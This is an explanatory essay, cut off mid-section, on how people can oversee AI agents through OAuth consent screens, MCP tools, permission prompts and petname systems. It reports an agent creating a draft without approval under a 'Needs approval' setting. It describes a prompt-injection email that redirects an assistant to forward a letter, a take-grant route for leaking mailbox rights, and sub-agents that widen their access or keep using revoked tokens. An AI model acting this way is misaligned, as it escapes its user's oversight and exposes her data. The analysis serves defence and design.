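# Whether people can oversee agents whose authority they cannot easily read: names, consent screens and permission prompts

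## What people hand over when they authorize an agent

Delegated authorization lets a program act in a person's accounts without being given their password. People use it when a printing service fetches photos from their online album or a scheduling tool reads their calendar. They now also use it for AI agents, which are systems that join a language model to tools and use those tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. A person who sets up such a connection makes a grant, which gives the program or agent the power to do something on their behalf. The same person usually becomes the agent's overseer, who should watch it and stop or correct it when it goes wrong.

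Someone who cannot tell what she has authorized an agent to do is badly placed to oversee it. For example, Ruth might connect an AI assistant to her private Gmail mailbox and her calendar so that it can answer routine messages and keep her appointments in order.

### The OAuth exchange

OAuth is the common protocol for letting one service act in another. Before OAuth, Ruth would have typed her mail password into the assistant's settings. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing a password this way. The third party had to store the password, typically in clear text. It got far more access than it needed, and the owner could not limit what it accessed or for how long. The owner could shut out one third party only by changing the password, which shut out all of them, and a break-in at any one exposed everything the password protected.

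OAuth gives the third party its own credential. Four parties take part: Ruth, who owns the account; the assistant, which the standard calls the "client"; the server that holds her mail; and an authorization server, which may be the same machine as the mail server. When Ruth clicks a button to connect her mailbox, the assistant sends her browser to the authorization server with a list of scopes. A scope is a label for a set of permissions, each of which lets a program perform a single operation, such as reading mail.

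Google's documentation for developers lists fourteen scopes for Gmail, each with a short description. They range from "See and edit your email labels" to "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail". Google tells developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets the app's needs, and to request the broadest one only if the app must delete mail without first moving it to the trash. The codes alone would mislead a reader, because the scope whose code ends in "compose" also covers sending. Suppose Ruth's assistant asks for the scope to read, compose and send her mail, along with the full calendar scope. Google says the calendar scope lets an app "see, edit, share, and permanently delete all the calendars you can access", which includes calendars that other people have shared with her.

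The authorization server then shows Ruth a consent screen, a page that lists the requested scopes and asks her to agree, usually once. *The Authorization Interface*, a guide for developers who build such pages, recommends showing the name of the service, the account she is using, the app's name and logo, the scopes in plain words, how long the access will last, and buttons to allow or deny. Services present the scopes quite differently. According to *User Interface*, another page of the same guide, Flickr also lists what the app will not be able to do, and GitHub marks each scope as read-only or read-write and gives a longer explanation in a drop-down.

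If Ruth clicks "allow", the authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with a temporary code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. The token is a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. The assistant presents it with every request, and the mail server checks it before answering. Ruth never sees the token, because it goes straight to the assistant without passing through her browser. Hardt counts this as a security benefit, since the browser could expose the token to others, "including the resource owner", who here is Ruth. This is sound security, but it means that Ruth cannot inspect what the servers check. She depends on the consent screen, her memory of it, and whatever list of connected apps the mail service keeps in its settings.

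An access token may expire quickly, but the grant can last longer. The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the assistant uses to get new access tokens of the same or narrower scope without Ruth's involvement. According to *The Authorization Interface*, most services do not end a grant automatically and expect users to review their connected apps from time to time and revoke the ones they no longer want. Revocation is an improvement over sharing a password because it cuts off one app without affecting the others, but it does not erase any copies of messages the app has already made.

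### What an agent adds

A printing service does roughly one thing with the access it is given, while Ruth's assistant decides what to do as it goes and may use tools that did not exist when she clicked "allow".

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside systems, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* by Granados (2026). An MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the inputs it takes. Ruth's application requests the list of tools from the server, passes it to the model, and carries out the calls the model chooses. MCP's current specification for tools, *Tools* (2026), describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them based on its own interpretation of what the user wants.

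If the list of tools changes, the server should notify applications that have subscribed to such notices, but Ruth learns of a new tool only if the maker of her application decided to show her. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) also introduced "incremental scope consent", which lets a connection request more scopes after the first agreement.

The Model Context Protocol overview states that users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations, but that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. The protocol's tools specification says there "should" always be a person who can deny a tool call, and that applications "should" ask for confirmation. In internet standards, "should" marks a recommendation that allows exceptions, unlike "must".

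Applications follow the recommendation mostly through permission prompts and standing rules. A permission prompt has the user allow or deny one action while the agent is working. For example, the assistant has written a reply to Ruth's landlord and asks whether to send it. A standing rule is a decision made in advance (allow, ask or never) about a class of actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, walked through five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found both. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. Under "Needs approval", they also saw it create an email draft without asking. They attributed this to automated review, in which a model judges whether an action may proceed in place of the user. Because the product is closed, they inferred this from its behaviour and browser logs.

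The Model Context Protocol's *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (2026) describes a draft extension that requires the application to get the user's approval before it sends a file. When no user is present, "agent policy" determines whether the application sends it.

By this stage Ruth's grant consists of the scopes she approved at Google, the tools now available, the rules in the assistant's settings, and any prompt she has answered with "always". Neither protocol requires a page that shows all of this together.

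### Holder, extent and duration

Ruth may not know who holds the grant, what it covers, or whether it is still in force. A screen can show her one of these without the others.

The consent screen identifies the holder by a name that the app's developer supplied. This is a nickname, a name that an entity chooses for itself and others can copy. (A petname is a private name that the user gives to one program's unforgeable identifier.) An agent's tools have names too. If the assistant has one tool called "search" from Ruth's mail server and another called "search" from a travel site, Ruth can't tell from a prompt that reads "Allow search?" which company would receive the query. The MCP specification advises applications to tell such tools apart, and warns them not to rely on the server's own name, because two servers may have the same one.

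A consent screen describes a program's permissions but not its authority, which is everything the program can bring about with those permissions, including effects through other programs. For example, a program that can read email may be able to get into other accounts, because links for resetting passwords arrive by email. Tools add a further difficulty, because the party that wants Ruth to use a tool also tells her what it does. MCP requires applications to treat a tool's annotations, which describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

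Duration is the easiest of these to overlook, because nothing on the screen shows that a grant has lasted longer than needed. If Ruth connects the assistant to plan one holiday, refresh tokens can keep it connected for years. Michael and Roesner found a similar problem with local permissions in the desktop agent Claude Cowork. A new session started without the folder permissions of earlier ones, but an old session reopened from the history still had them. They found no way to revoke those permissions permanently except through operating-system settings or by uninstalling the app.

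A grant of authority is legible if the overseer can correctly say, from what the screen shows her, who holds it, what it allows and how long it lasts. If she gets any of these wrong, the grant is not legible to her, even if she feels well informed.

### What effective oversight requires

Guidelines and laws often call for "meaningful" human oversight of AI. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "meaningful" as a synonym for "effective" and take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk. On their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

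- Causal power: she can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world.
- Epistemic access: she has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation.
- Self-control: she can decide for any path of action open to her and follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions: she wants what her role requires, here the reduction of risk.

In their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so they shorten the definition to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They allow that effectiveness comes in degrees and that what counts as "sufficient" depends on the setting.

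Ruth has causal power if her "deny" and "revoke" buttons work. Sterz and colleagues do not count pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does nothing. A "Needs approval" setting comes close to being a pseudo-option when a model approves an action without Ruth seeing it. Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the task. Their example is a person whose mind wanders while overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles because nothing happens. Ruth's attention is more likely to fade by the fortieth prompt of the day through habituation, the fall in attention to a signal as it is repeated. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, connects self-control with a stimulating task and some autonomy, and a run of near-identical prompts offers little of either. Ruth's intentions are also mixed, because she is the customer as well as the overseer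 and wants the reply sent.

An unreadable grant deprives the overseer of epistemic access, a condition that for Sterz and colleagues includes knowing what the system is doing, what the risks are, how people can influence it and what effects that would have. If Ruth does not know that last year's assistant still has access to her mailbox, she has no reason to press the revoke button, even though it works. If she knows that an app is sending odd messages but not which one, she may revoke the wrong app's access.

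Ruth needs to know the limits of the grant beforehand because some actions go through under a standing rule, by automated review or in her absence, without her seeing them first. Sterz and colleagues ask for enough knowledge, not perfect knowledge, so she could do without understanding the grant if every consequential action produced a prompt, the prompt stated the true recipient and effect, and she read it, but MCP guarantees none of these conditions.

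Sterz and colleagues derived the four conditions from conceptual analysis and did not test them on overseers. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that power and knowledge are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether the participants actually knew less.

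### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, but it does not define "effectively". The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text of this requirement as of 27 July 2026. The system must enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation; to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output; to interpret the system's output correctly; to disregard, override or reverse that output; and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

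Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list. Overriding and stopping require causal power and self-control, and understanding and interpreting require epistemic access. Little in the list corresponds to fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list omits the system's input. It also has no item for a system's access to other services, so the scopes of an agent like Ruth's would have to count among its "capacities".

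The article does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 available on EUR-Lex, sets the date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Ruth would gain little from the article even in 2028. An assistant for private mail is not ordinarily a high-risk system, and the definition of a "deployer" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the text, excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity. The article therefore imposes no duty for most consumer agents, though it can still be used as a standard for judging them.

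### The proposed answers

Designers have five broad answers to the problem, each based on a different assumption about what goes wrong. The first is to describe grants more clearly, which helps if people read consent screens and act on them. The second is to ask less often, in the hope that people will pay real attention to the remaining prompts. The third is to let people set rules in advance, when they are calmer than in the middle of a task, which works if they can foresee what the agent will encounter. The fourth is to have a model decide which requests to approve. Boredom doesn't affect a model's decisions, but they can be wrong, and the overseer has no part in them. The fifth is to drop the separate permission prompt and treat the user's own action as the grant. For example, when Ruth picks one attachment in a file chooser, the assistant gets access to that file and no other.

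## Theory: what an overseer must know about an agent's powers

Sterz and colleagues ask for "sufficient" knowledge, which leaves open what Ruth has to know about her assistant. In 2002 Ka-Ping Yee, a computer scientist who studied secure interface design, proposed a model that makes the requirement more exact by comparing what a user believes the programs around her can do with what they can really do.

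### Yee's model

In the model, the user sees her computer as a set of actors, meaning anything she takes to act independently, such as a program or another person. Call them A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, where A₀ is the user herself. She believes that each actor Aᵢ has a set Pᵢ of possible actions that could affect her. Write Rᵢ for the set of actions it can really take. From her point of view, the system is safe if two conditions hold:

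- Pᵢ ⊇ Rᵢ for every actor except herself: whatever another actor can do, she believes it can do.
- P₀ ⊆ R₀ for herself: whatever she believes she can do, she can do.

The conditions are opposite because overestimating a power and underestimating it have different consequences. If Ruth wrongly thinks the assistant can delete her contacts, she is more careful than she needs to be, but if she wrongly thinks it can't, she has no reason to keep a copy. With her own powers, overestimating is the harmful mistake, because she may count on a way of stopping the assistant that doesn't work.

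Suppose Ruth's assistant is A₁ and holds the scopes from the earlier example, which let it read and send mail and give it full use of her calendars. Ruth also helps run a shared calendar for her choir.

| Action | Ruth believes the assistant can do it | It can do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read her mail | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail in her name | Yes | Yes |
| Add and move her appointments | Yes | Yes |
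| Permanently delete the choir's calendar | No | Yes |

The last row breaks the first condition. One action that is in R₁ but not in P₁ is enough to break it, however accurate Ruth's other beliefs are. The harm also goes beyond the deletion itself, because Ruth keeps no backup of the choir's calendar, and if the calendar disappears she will suspect another singer before she suspects the assistant.

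Ruth may also be wrong about what she herself can do. She thinks she can cut the assistant off by deleting its app from her phone, but the mail service still has the grant on record and the assistant's servers still have their tokens. "Cut it off by deleting the app" is therefore in P₀ but not in R₀.

Both kinds of set change over time. R₁ grows when a tool server adds a tool, and P₁ shrinks as Ruth forgets what she agreed to. The conditions can therefore hold when she clicks "allow" and fail a month later, even if no one has deceived her.

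### True bounds and tight bounds

Ruth could satisfy both conditions by believing that the assistant might take any action, so that P₁ contains every action, and that she can take none herself, so that P₀ is empty. Nothing the assistant did could then surprise her, but she would be useless as an overseer.

A consent screen that read "this app may use your account in any way" would put her in much the same position. The sentence is a true upper bound on what the app can do, but it would be equally true of every app, so it gives her no reason to accept one and refuse another. If the choir's calendar vanished and she had five connected apps with this description, it wouldn't help her rule out any of them.

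A useful bound therefore has to be tight as well as true, so P₁ should contain all of R₁ and little else. How much else is acceptable depends on the decisions Ruth has to make. She can be vague about whether the assistant can recolour her labels, but not about whether it can send mail. Yee's second condition, which covers her beliefs about herself, needs a similar addition, because an overseer must know at least one working way to stop the agent.

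### Principles for grants

Yee also set out ten principles for designing secure interfaces, supported by examples of real problems rather than experiments. Seven of the principles directly concern grants, and the model helps explain the purpose of each.

Explicit authority requires that an actor gain the user's authority only when the user does something she understands as granting it. R₁ then grows only when Ruth can update P₁. A tool that appears in the assistant's list overnight violates the principle. An "always allow" button that she pressed to dismiss a prompt arguably violates it too, since she did not understand it as a lasting grant.

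People forget what they have authorized, so the user also needs visibility, an easy way to review which actors currently hold authority over her affairs. Revocability gives her an easy way to take that authority back where possible. The mail service's page of connected apps offers both for OAuth grants, but not for the standing rules in the assistant's own settings.

Identifiability requires that different actors and different actions look different to the user, and that nobody can fake the difference. Knowing what A₁ and A₂ can do is of little use to Ruth if she can't tell which is which. Zooko's triangle is a puzzle about why names that meet this principle are hard to design.

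Two further principles concern the terms in which Ruth can think and give instructions. Appropriate boundaries means that the system makes the distinctions that matter to the user. Gmail's scopes separate reading from sending, but Ruth may care more about separating her landlord's emails from her doctor's. Expressiveness means that she can state the policy she wants without undue trouble, for instance "answer my landlord and never open anything from the clinic". If the available scopes can't exclude the clinic's emails, she has to choose between granting too much access and granting none, even if the consent screen is perfectly worded.

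The principle of clarity is that the effect of a decision should be apparent to users before they make it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies the same idea to agents: a confirmation should describe the actual external effect and not merely restate the model's plan. A prompt that shows the message, the recipients and the attachment is stronger than one that reads only "continue?". This helps Ruth only if the application takes the recipients on the screen from the action it is about to carry out, because a summary by the model could be wrong.

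### Permission and authority

The model leaves open whether R₁ should contain the assistant's permissions or its authority. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that authority is what matters, both for getting programs to cooperate and for limiting the damage they can do. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has the authority to read the file without having permission. His authority depends on both how permissions are arranged and how Alice behaves.

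Password resets by email give Ruth's assistant authority of this kind, even over her account at an online shop that doesn't know the assistant exists. If the assistant can open web pages as well as read her mail, it can reset her password and gain control of the account, and each step uses a permission that Ruth or the shop meant to give.

This route is common. In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter cite a 2018 survey of 239 high-traffic websites, 89.1% of which let users reset a password through email alone. A second login factor often doesn't block this route. The paper also cites a test on 71 live accounts at sites that offer a second factor, in which the testers recovered 52.1% of the accounts with access only to the registered email address. These figures describe websites' policies in samples that researchers chose, so they don't measure the share of Ruth's accounts that someone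 could open through her mailbox.

She is unlikely to know that share either. In *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022) drew up "account access graphs" with 20 people, diagrams whose arrows run from each password, device or account to the other accounts it opens. The participants did not know how their own accounts fitted together, and they underestimated how important the critical ones were. The interviews show that people can use such a web of accounts every day without seeing it, though 20 are too few to show how widespread the problem is. *User Account Access Graphs*, which introduced these diagrams, stresses that the resulting security problems do not show up when each account is considered in isolation, and a consent screen for Gmail covers only the Gmail account.

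If R₁ means permissions, Ruth can get P₁ right by reading the screen carefully. But for someone worried about consequences, R₁ should mean authority, and the screen leaves out part of what she needs to judge that.

Nobody can state a program's authority exactly without knowing how every program it deals with will behave, so Miller and Shapiro work with bounds. An analyst who looks only at the arrangement of permissions must assume that each program will do whatever it is able to do. This analysis can reliably show that a program cannot do something, but otherwise shows only that it might. For a program with access to Ruth's mailbox, the things it might do cover a good part of her life online. The bound is correct but loose, and an analyst who also knows how some of the programs behave can tighten it.

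A language model's behaviour is hard to predict, but an overseer can rely on the known behaviour of a different program. Miller and Shapiro describe small, simple programs that limit what arbitrarily complex and untrusted programs can do. For example, someone could put a filter between the assistant and the mailbox that passes on only the landlord's letters. Ruth or her adviser would then have to understand only the filter to know that the assistant can't read a password link from the shop.

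The other way to tighten the bound is to give the agent less power at the start. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two Unix commands that copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open. The program needs no other access, although ordinary Unix systems still give it that access. A system that removed this extra access could describe the program's access to files completely by showing the two files. File choosers that hand over only the chosen file use the same idea.

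### Confused deputies and chains of delegation

A description of an agent's powers can be true and tight and still mislead the overseer about who is able to use them.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) kept statistics on its own use. The engineers had given it a licence to write files in its home directory for this purpose. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it write to the file, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

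Hardy traces the accident to the compiler having authority from two sources, the licence and the user, with no way to specify which it was using. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, references that each identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to pass the compiler one for the output file, and would not have had one for the billing file.

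*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the AI version similarly. A user asks for a resource she has no permission to access, and the agent, which does have permission, uses its own permissions when it should use hers. In the paper's example, an employee asks to see everyone's salaries and gets them from an agent with administrative access to the personnel database.

Ruth's case is the reverse, because the authority is hers and the instruction may come from somebody else. Suppose a stranger sends her an email containing a line that tells the assistant to forward the landlord's latest letter to a certain address. If the assistant obeys, it uses Ruth's authority for the stranger's purpose. In Yee's terms, by authorizing A₁ she also enlarged Rⱼ for everyone who can send her mail. Some strangers who could previously only send her letters may now be able to get letters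 out of her mailbox. No consent screen mentioned them, though the description of the assistant may have been correct in every detail.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, deals with this by using two separate diagrams. The first records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The second records where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. Deciding whether to allow an action requires both, because the first shows what authority is available and the second shows whether the content that prompted the action is allowed to trigger its use. The consent screen shows Ruth only one arrow from the first diagram, the one from her to the assistant.

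The chain usually has more links than that diagram shows. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers: the human user, the organization that runs the agent, the main agent, the sub-agents it starts, and the tools they call. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes three ways such a chain can go wrong. A worker agent can leak data through an outside connection that the framework has exposed to it, create another agent with broader access than its own, or keep using a live token after the user has cancelled the task.

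How much Ruth has to know about the chain depends on how the system handles delegation. If every holder can pass on only part of what it has, and cancelling the first grant cancels everything below it, then she can ignore the sub-agents, because an accurate description of the first grant covers the most that anything in the chain can do. This no longer holds if a sub-agent brings its own credentials. "Nothing further down the chain can do more than this" is therefore one of the most useful statements a consent screen could contain, provided that the system enforces it.

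### Whether anyone can work out where a right will end up

Before letting the assistant read her mail, Ruth might ask whether an advertiser could ever gain the right to read it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) wrote in *Protection in Operating Systems* that, at a minimum, a user about to give away a right should be able to tell whether this can lead to its "further leakage" to "truly unauthorized subjects". They then proved that no general procedure can always answer this question.

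Harrison and colleagues model access rights as a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a file enter "read" in a friend's cell for that file. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell where it was absent. Anyone allowed to pass on a right could leak it, so before checking for leaks, Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting from the table everyone whom the user trusts not to do so.

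The proof shows that such a table can imitate any Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the subject for the next cell. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, at the machine's current position, the machine's internal state. Each command carries out one of the machine's moves. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can decide for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can decide for every table whether a right will leak. Harrison and colleagues add that, for at least one fixed set of commands, no procedure gives the correct answer for every starting table.

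In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects its main result. They also proved that result for a narrower question, closer to Ruth's, of whether a particular subject can obtain a particular right over a particular object.

The question is easier to settle for some restricted systems. In the take-grant model, a subject with a "take" right over something can take any right that the thing holds, and a subject with a "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new objects and give up rights. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* contrasts the 1976 theorem with this model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year and in which the time needed to settle the question grows only in proportion to the system's size.

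An easy computation can still have a surprising answer. Suppose the assistant can read Ruth's mailbox and has a take right over a translation tool. The tool has no rights over the assistant, so it seems unable to get at the mail. But if both take part, four steps are enough:

1. The tool creates a new folder, over which it has take and grant rights.
2. The assistant takes from the tool the grant right over the folder.
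3. The assistant grants the folder the right to read the mailbox.
4. The tool takes that right from the folder.

The arrow from the assistant to the tool allowed a right to pass from the tool to the assistant. A program can find such a route quickly, but a person reading a list of permissions probably would not. The assistant could play its part without malice if a text persuaded it to carry out steps 2 and 3.

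The theorem limits consent screens less than its fame suggests. A service can still find out what the assistant may do now by looking up the present entries in the table. The theorem also doesn't show that, under Google's rules or anyone else's, it is undecidable whether the assistant could later gain more access. Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take it to mean that this calculation is never possible, when it shows only that one can design rules for which it is impossible. A service can choose rules that make the answer obvious, such as a rule that no app may pass its access to another.

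The theorem does rule out a universal checker that could take any collection of services, each with its own rules, and tell Ruth where her rights might end up. An agent that connects services from many companies gives her a reason to want such a checker. For her to have one, either the companies would have to agree on simple common rules, or she would have to accept "maybe" as an answer in some cases.

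An app that cannot share its access may still be able to share everything it reads. For example, an assistant that pastes the text of a letter into a message to an advertiser discloses the letter without transferring any rights. Because the proof covers only rights, even a proof that an app cannot share its access would guarantee less than an overseer might think.

### Whether an overseer could do without legibility

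An overseer who can't read the grant does not have effective oversight as Sterz and colleagues define it. But Ruth might still be safe without reading it if the system enforces limits or she can undo whatever goes wrong.

An overseer sometimes needs to know only the limits on an agent's powers. Miller and Shapiro point out that Solitaire needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save to a file that the player picks. If the system enforced these limits, the player could ignore the game's inner workings. She would still have a belief about its powers, roughly that it can't touch anything else, but this belief is short, and an expert could check it once for millions of players.

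A mail assistant is harder to confine because its work consists of the same operations that could hurt Ruth. *DelegateGuard* shows that if each delegate receives only a narrowed part of its parent's authority, the system can block leaks to unapproved destinations, stop delegates from gaining power, and make revoked tokens useless. But the paper also proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what passes through can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders. For example, Ruth has allowed the assistant to write to her landlord. A message that confirms the plumber's visit and one that reveals her bank balance are the same operation with the same recipient, so such a monitor must allow both or neither.

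Separating them requires reading the messages and judging what Ruth would be willing to tell her landlord. Limits alone can't supply that judgement, so it has to come from Ruth, or from a person or model with enough information about her purposes to stand in for her.

Ruth needs less foresight to undo harm than to prevent it. If the assistant archives the wrong message or moves an appointment to the wrong day, she can correct the mistake without having known beforehand that it was possible. But she does have to notice in time and find out which program was responsible. Surapani and colleagues therefore want every consequential action to be traceable to the person whose authority it used, and open to challenge afterwards. With a good record of actions, Ruth can know less about what a grant allows, but she still needs to know just as much about who holds it. Some harm can't be undone, such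 as the landlord seeing the bank balance.

The two methods work better together, because limits on what an agent can do leave less to describe and so make a grant easier to read. If the assistant can write drafts but not send them, can archive but not delete, and cannot reach other websites or pass data to other programs, Ruth has less to check. If she can also reverse any of its changes for thirty days, she could use it quite safely while knowing very little, and what she needs to know would fit on a small screen. She would still have to know which company runs the assistant, because that company would see her mail.

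So legibility is not always necessary for safety. Ruth doesn't need it if she would tolerate or could reverse the worst the agent could do, but she does need it when one permission covers both what she wants and what she would refuse, as the permission to write to her landlord does.

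## Theory: why names are hard to make both readable and trustworthy

Yee's principle of identifiability requires that Ruth can tell one program from another and that nobody can pass one off as another. Most screens try to meet it by showing a name. Ruth has to recognize the name, and it has to refer to the program she has in mind. In 2001 the programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn gave a reason it is hard for one name to meet both requirements.

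### Zooko's triangle

Wilcox-O'Hearn conjectured in *Names* (2001) that a naming system can have at most two of these properties:

- Human-meaningful: people can remember the names and use them.
- Secure: an attacker cannot make a lookup return an incorrect answer, given some policy on who owns which name.
- Decentralized: no central authority controls the names.

A name that people can check without trusting anybody has to carry its own proof. For example, a program can create a pair of matching numbers, publish one and keep the other secret. If software computes the program's name from the published number, only a program that has the secret number can prove that the name is its own. Nobody can forge such a name, which writers on naming call a key. But its characters come from the calculation, so hardly anybody could remember it. *Petnames* (Lemmer-Webber, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives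 the example `did:example:fbc0f54d1a084b469490ff78d55632ea`.

A name that Ruth can remember, such as "Mail Helper", has no such tie to a particular program, so somebody has to decide which program it belongs to. If one authority decides, the names are no longer decentralized, but if each program can pick its own name, an impostor can pick the same one.

People call the conjecture Zooko's triangle because drawings of it put one property at each corner. Each familiar kind of name then has two of the three:

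| Kind of name | Human-meaningful | Secure | Decentralized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nickname, such as "Mail Helper" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Domain name, such as example.com | Yes | Yes | No |
| Key | No | Yes | Yes |

Finch (2012) objects that the properties are not independent. A central authority can reassign a name, which amounts to attacking the link between the name and its owner, so a centralized name is never fully secure. Under Wilcox-O'Hearn's definition, it could be secure only if the policy is that a name belongs to whomever the authority chooses. Such a policy would not have helped the users of Hushmail, an email provider. A commenter under *Petnames* (2006), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, recalls that an attacker telephoned Hushmail's domain registrar in April 2005 and learned enough to send its users to a defaced page.

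### Blockchain names and lookalikes

Wilcox-O'Hearn admitted having no proof, and asked anyone with a counterexample to start by saying who should own a name. In Namecoin, a blockchain naming system, a name belongs to whoever registered it first. Many computers keep copies of one ledger and agree on the order of its entries, so Ruth could look up the owner of a readable name without relying on any authority.

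*Revisiting Zooko's triangle* (2014) accepts that Namecoin has all three properties but argues that this does not refute the conjecture, because Namecoin's security is weaker than the original definition requires. Its computers agree only after some time, and only if not too many of them cheat. The essay proposes treating the properties as matters of degree, for instance by asking how many dishonest computers it takes to change an answer.

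Lookalike names are a more serious objection for someone in Ruth's position. Marc Stiegler's 2005 paper *An Introduction to Petname Systems*, quoted by commenters on Schneier's blog, distinguishes forging a name from mimicking it. A forged name is an exact duplicate that neither a person nor a machine can tell from the original, while a mimicked one is similar enough to fool a person. A computer treats paypal.com and paypa1.com as unrelated names, but Ruth may mistake one for the other. Stiegler therefore counts domain names as insecure, contrary to the table above.

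A ledger prevents forgery but not mimicry. It records who registered "mail-helper", but that may not be the company Ruth has heard of, and someone else can register "mail-he1per" the next day. In a discussion under iang's post *Marc Stiegler* (2005), Stiegler points out that even an honest owner of marcs@skyhunter.net might receive mail meant for marcs@skyhunter.com. Lemmer-Webber and colleagues suggest a registry that sells a name together with all similar names. That would help, but someone would have to decide which names count as similar, and this gives the registry some of the central control that a blockchain was meant to remove.

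In *Why Naming Matters*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reject the triangle because they think it rests on two mistaken definitions. They say it equates decentralization with the absence of coordination, when what matters is who has control, and requires a name to prove its own ownership, which only a key can do. They would keep domain names, where each owner controls the names below its own, bind each name to a key, and let every organization choose whom it trusts to certify keys. People could then judge for themselves a statement such as "ucla.edu vouches for alice.ucla.edu". This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the triangle as a theorem, but the proposal doesn't prevent mimicry, because the owner of a lookalike domain can vouch for its own agents just as readably.

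### Petnames

The conjecture limits what one kind of name can do, and a petname system uses several kinds together. In *Security Usability of Petname Systems* (2009), Ferdous, Jøsang and colleagues trace the idea to the company Electric Communities. In 2000 Jonathan Shapiro, inspired by the work of Mark Miller and others there, described a scheme that gave each thing a "true name", a nickname and a petname. A few months later Miller set out the same structure and replaced "true name" with "key". Miller and Shapiro also wrote *Paradigm Regained*. Stiegler's 2005 paper explained how the parts interact and listed what such a system must do.

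*Pet Names* reproduces Stiegler's definitions. Any number of key owners may choose the same nickname, but a petname is private to one user and refers to exactly one key. For Ruth's assistant, the system would work like this:

1. When the assistant first connects, Ruth's software receives its key and its nickname, "Mail Helper".
2. The software shows the nickname as an unconfirmed claim and may suggest it as a petname. Ruth types "Home mail" instead.
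3. The software warns her if her choice resembles a petname she already uses, and then stores the pair.
4. Wherever the key turns up, in a prompt or a log or a list of connected apps, the software displays "Home mail". Where Ruth types "Home mail", it substitutes the key.
5. If a program with any other key contacts her, its lack of a petname is visible.

The pairing between keys and petnames has to be one-to-one. If two keys shared a petname, Ruth couldn't tell their owners apart. Stiegler asks how the software should choose which petname to show if one key had two.

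The mapping also has to run in both directions. A browser bookmark leads from Ruth's private name to a site, so she is safe when she uses it. But if she follows a link in an email, the bookmark doesn't show her own name for the site she reaches. *Petname Tool* describes a browser extension by Tyler Close that adds this return direction. Ruth attaches a note to her bank's site, and the note appears whenever she is on that site, however she got there. If an email link takes her to a page that looks like her bank's but the note doesn't appear, the email is probably a fraud. The return direction matters even more with agents, because a permission prompt reaches Ruth without her having looked anyone up.

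### Introductions and edge names

Petnames are private, so two people talking about a third may use different names. In Miller's example, from the discussion on Schneier's blog, one person knows a woman as "Ms. Jones" and another knows her as "Shirley". If the first person's software sends her key instead of the name, the second person's software can display "Shirley". Miller calls this translation on introduction.

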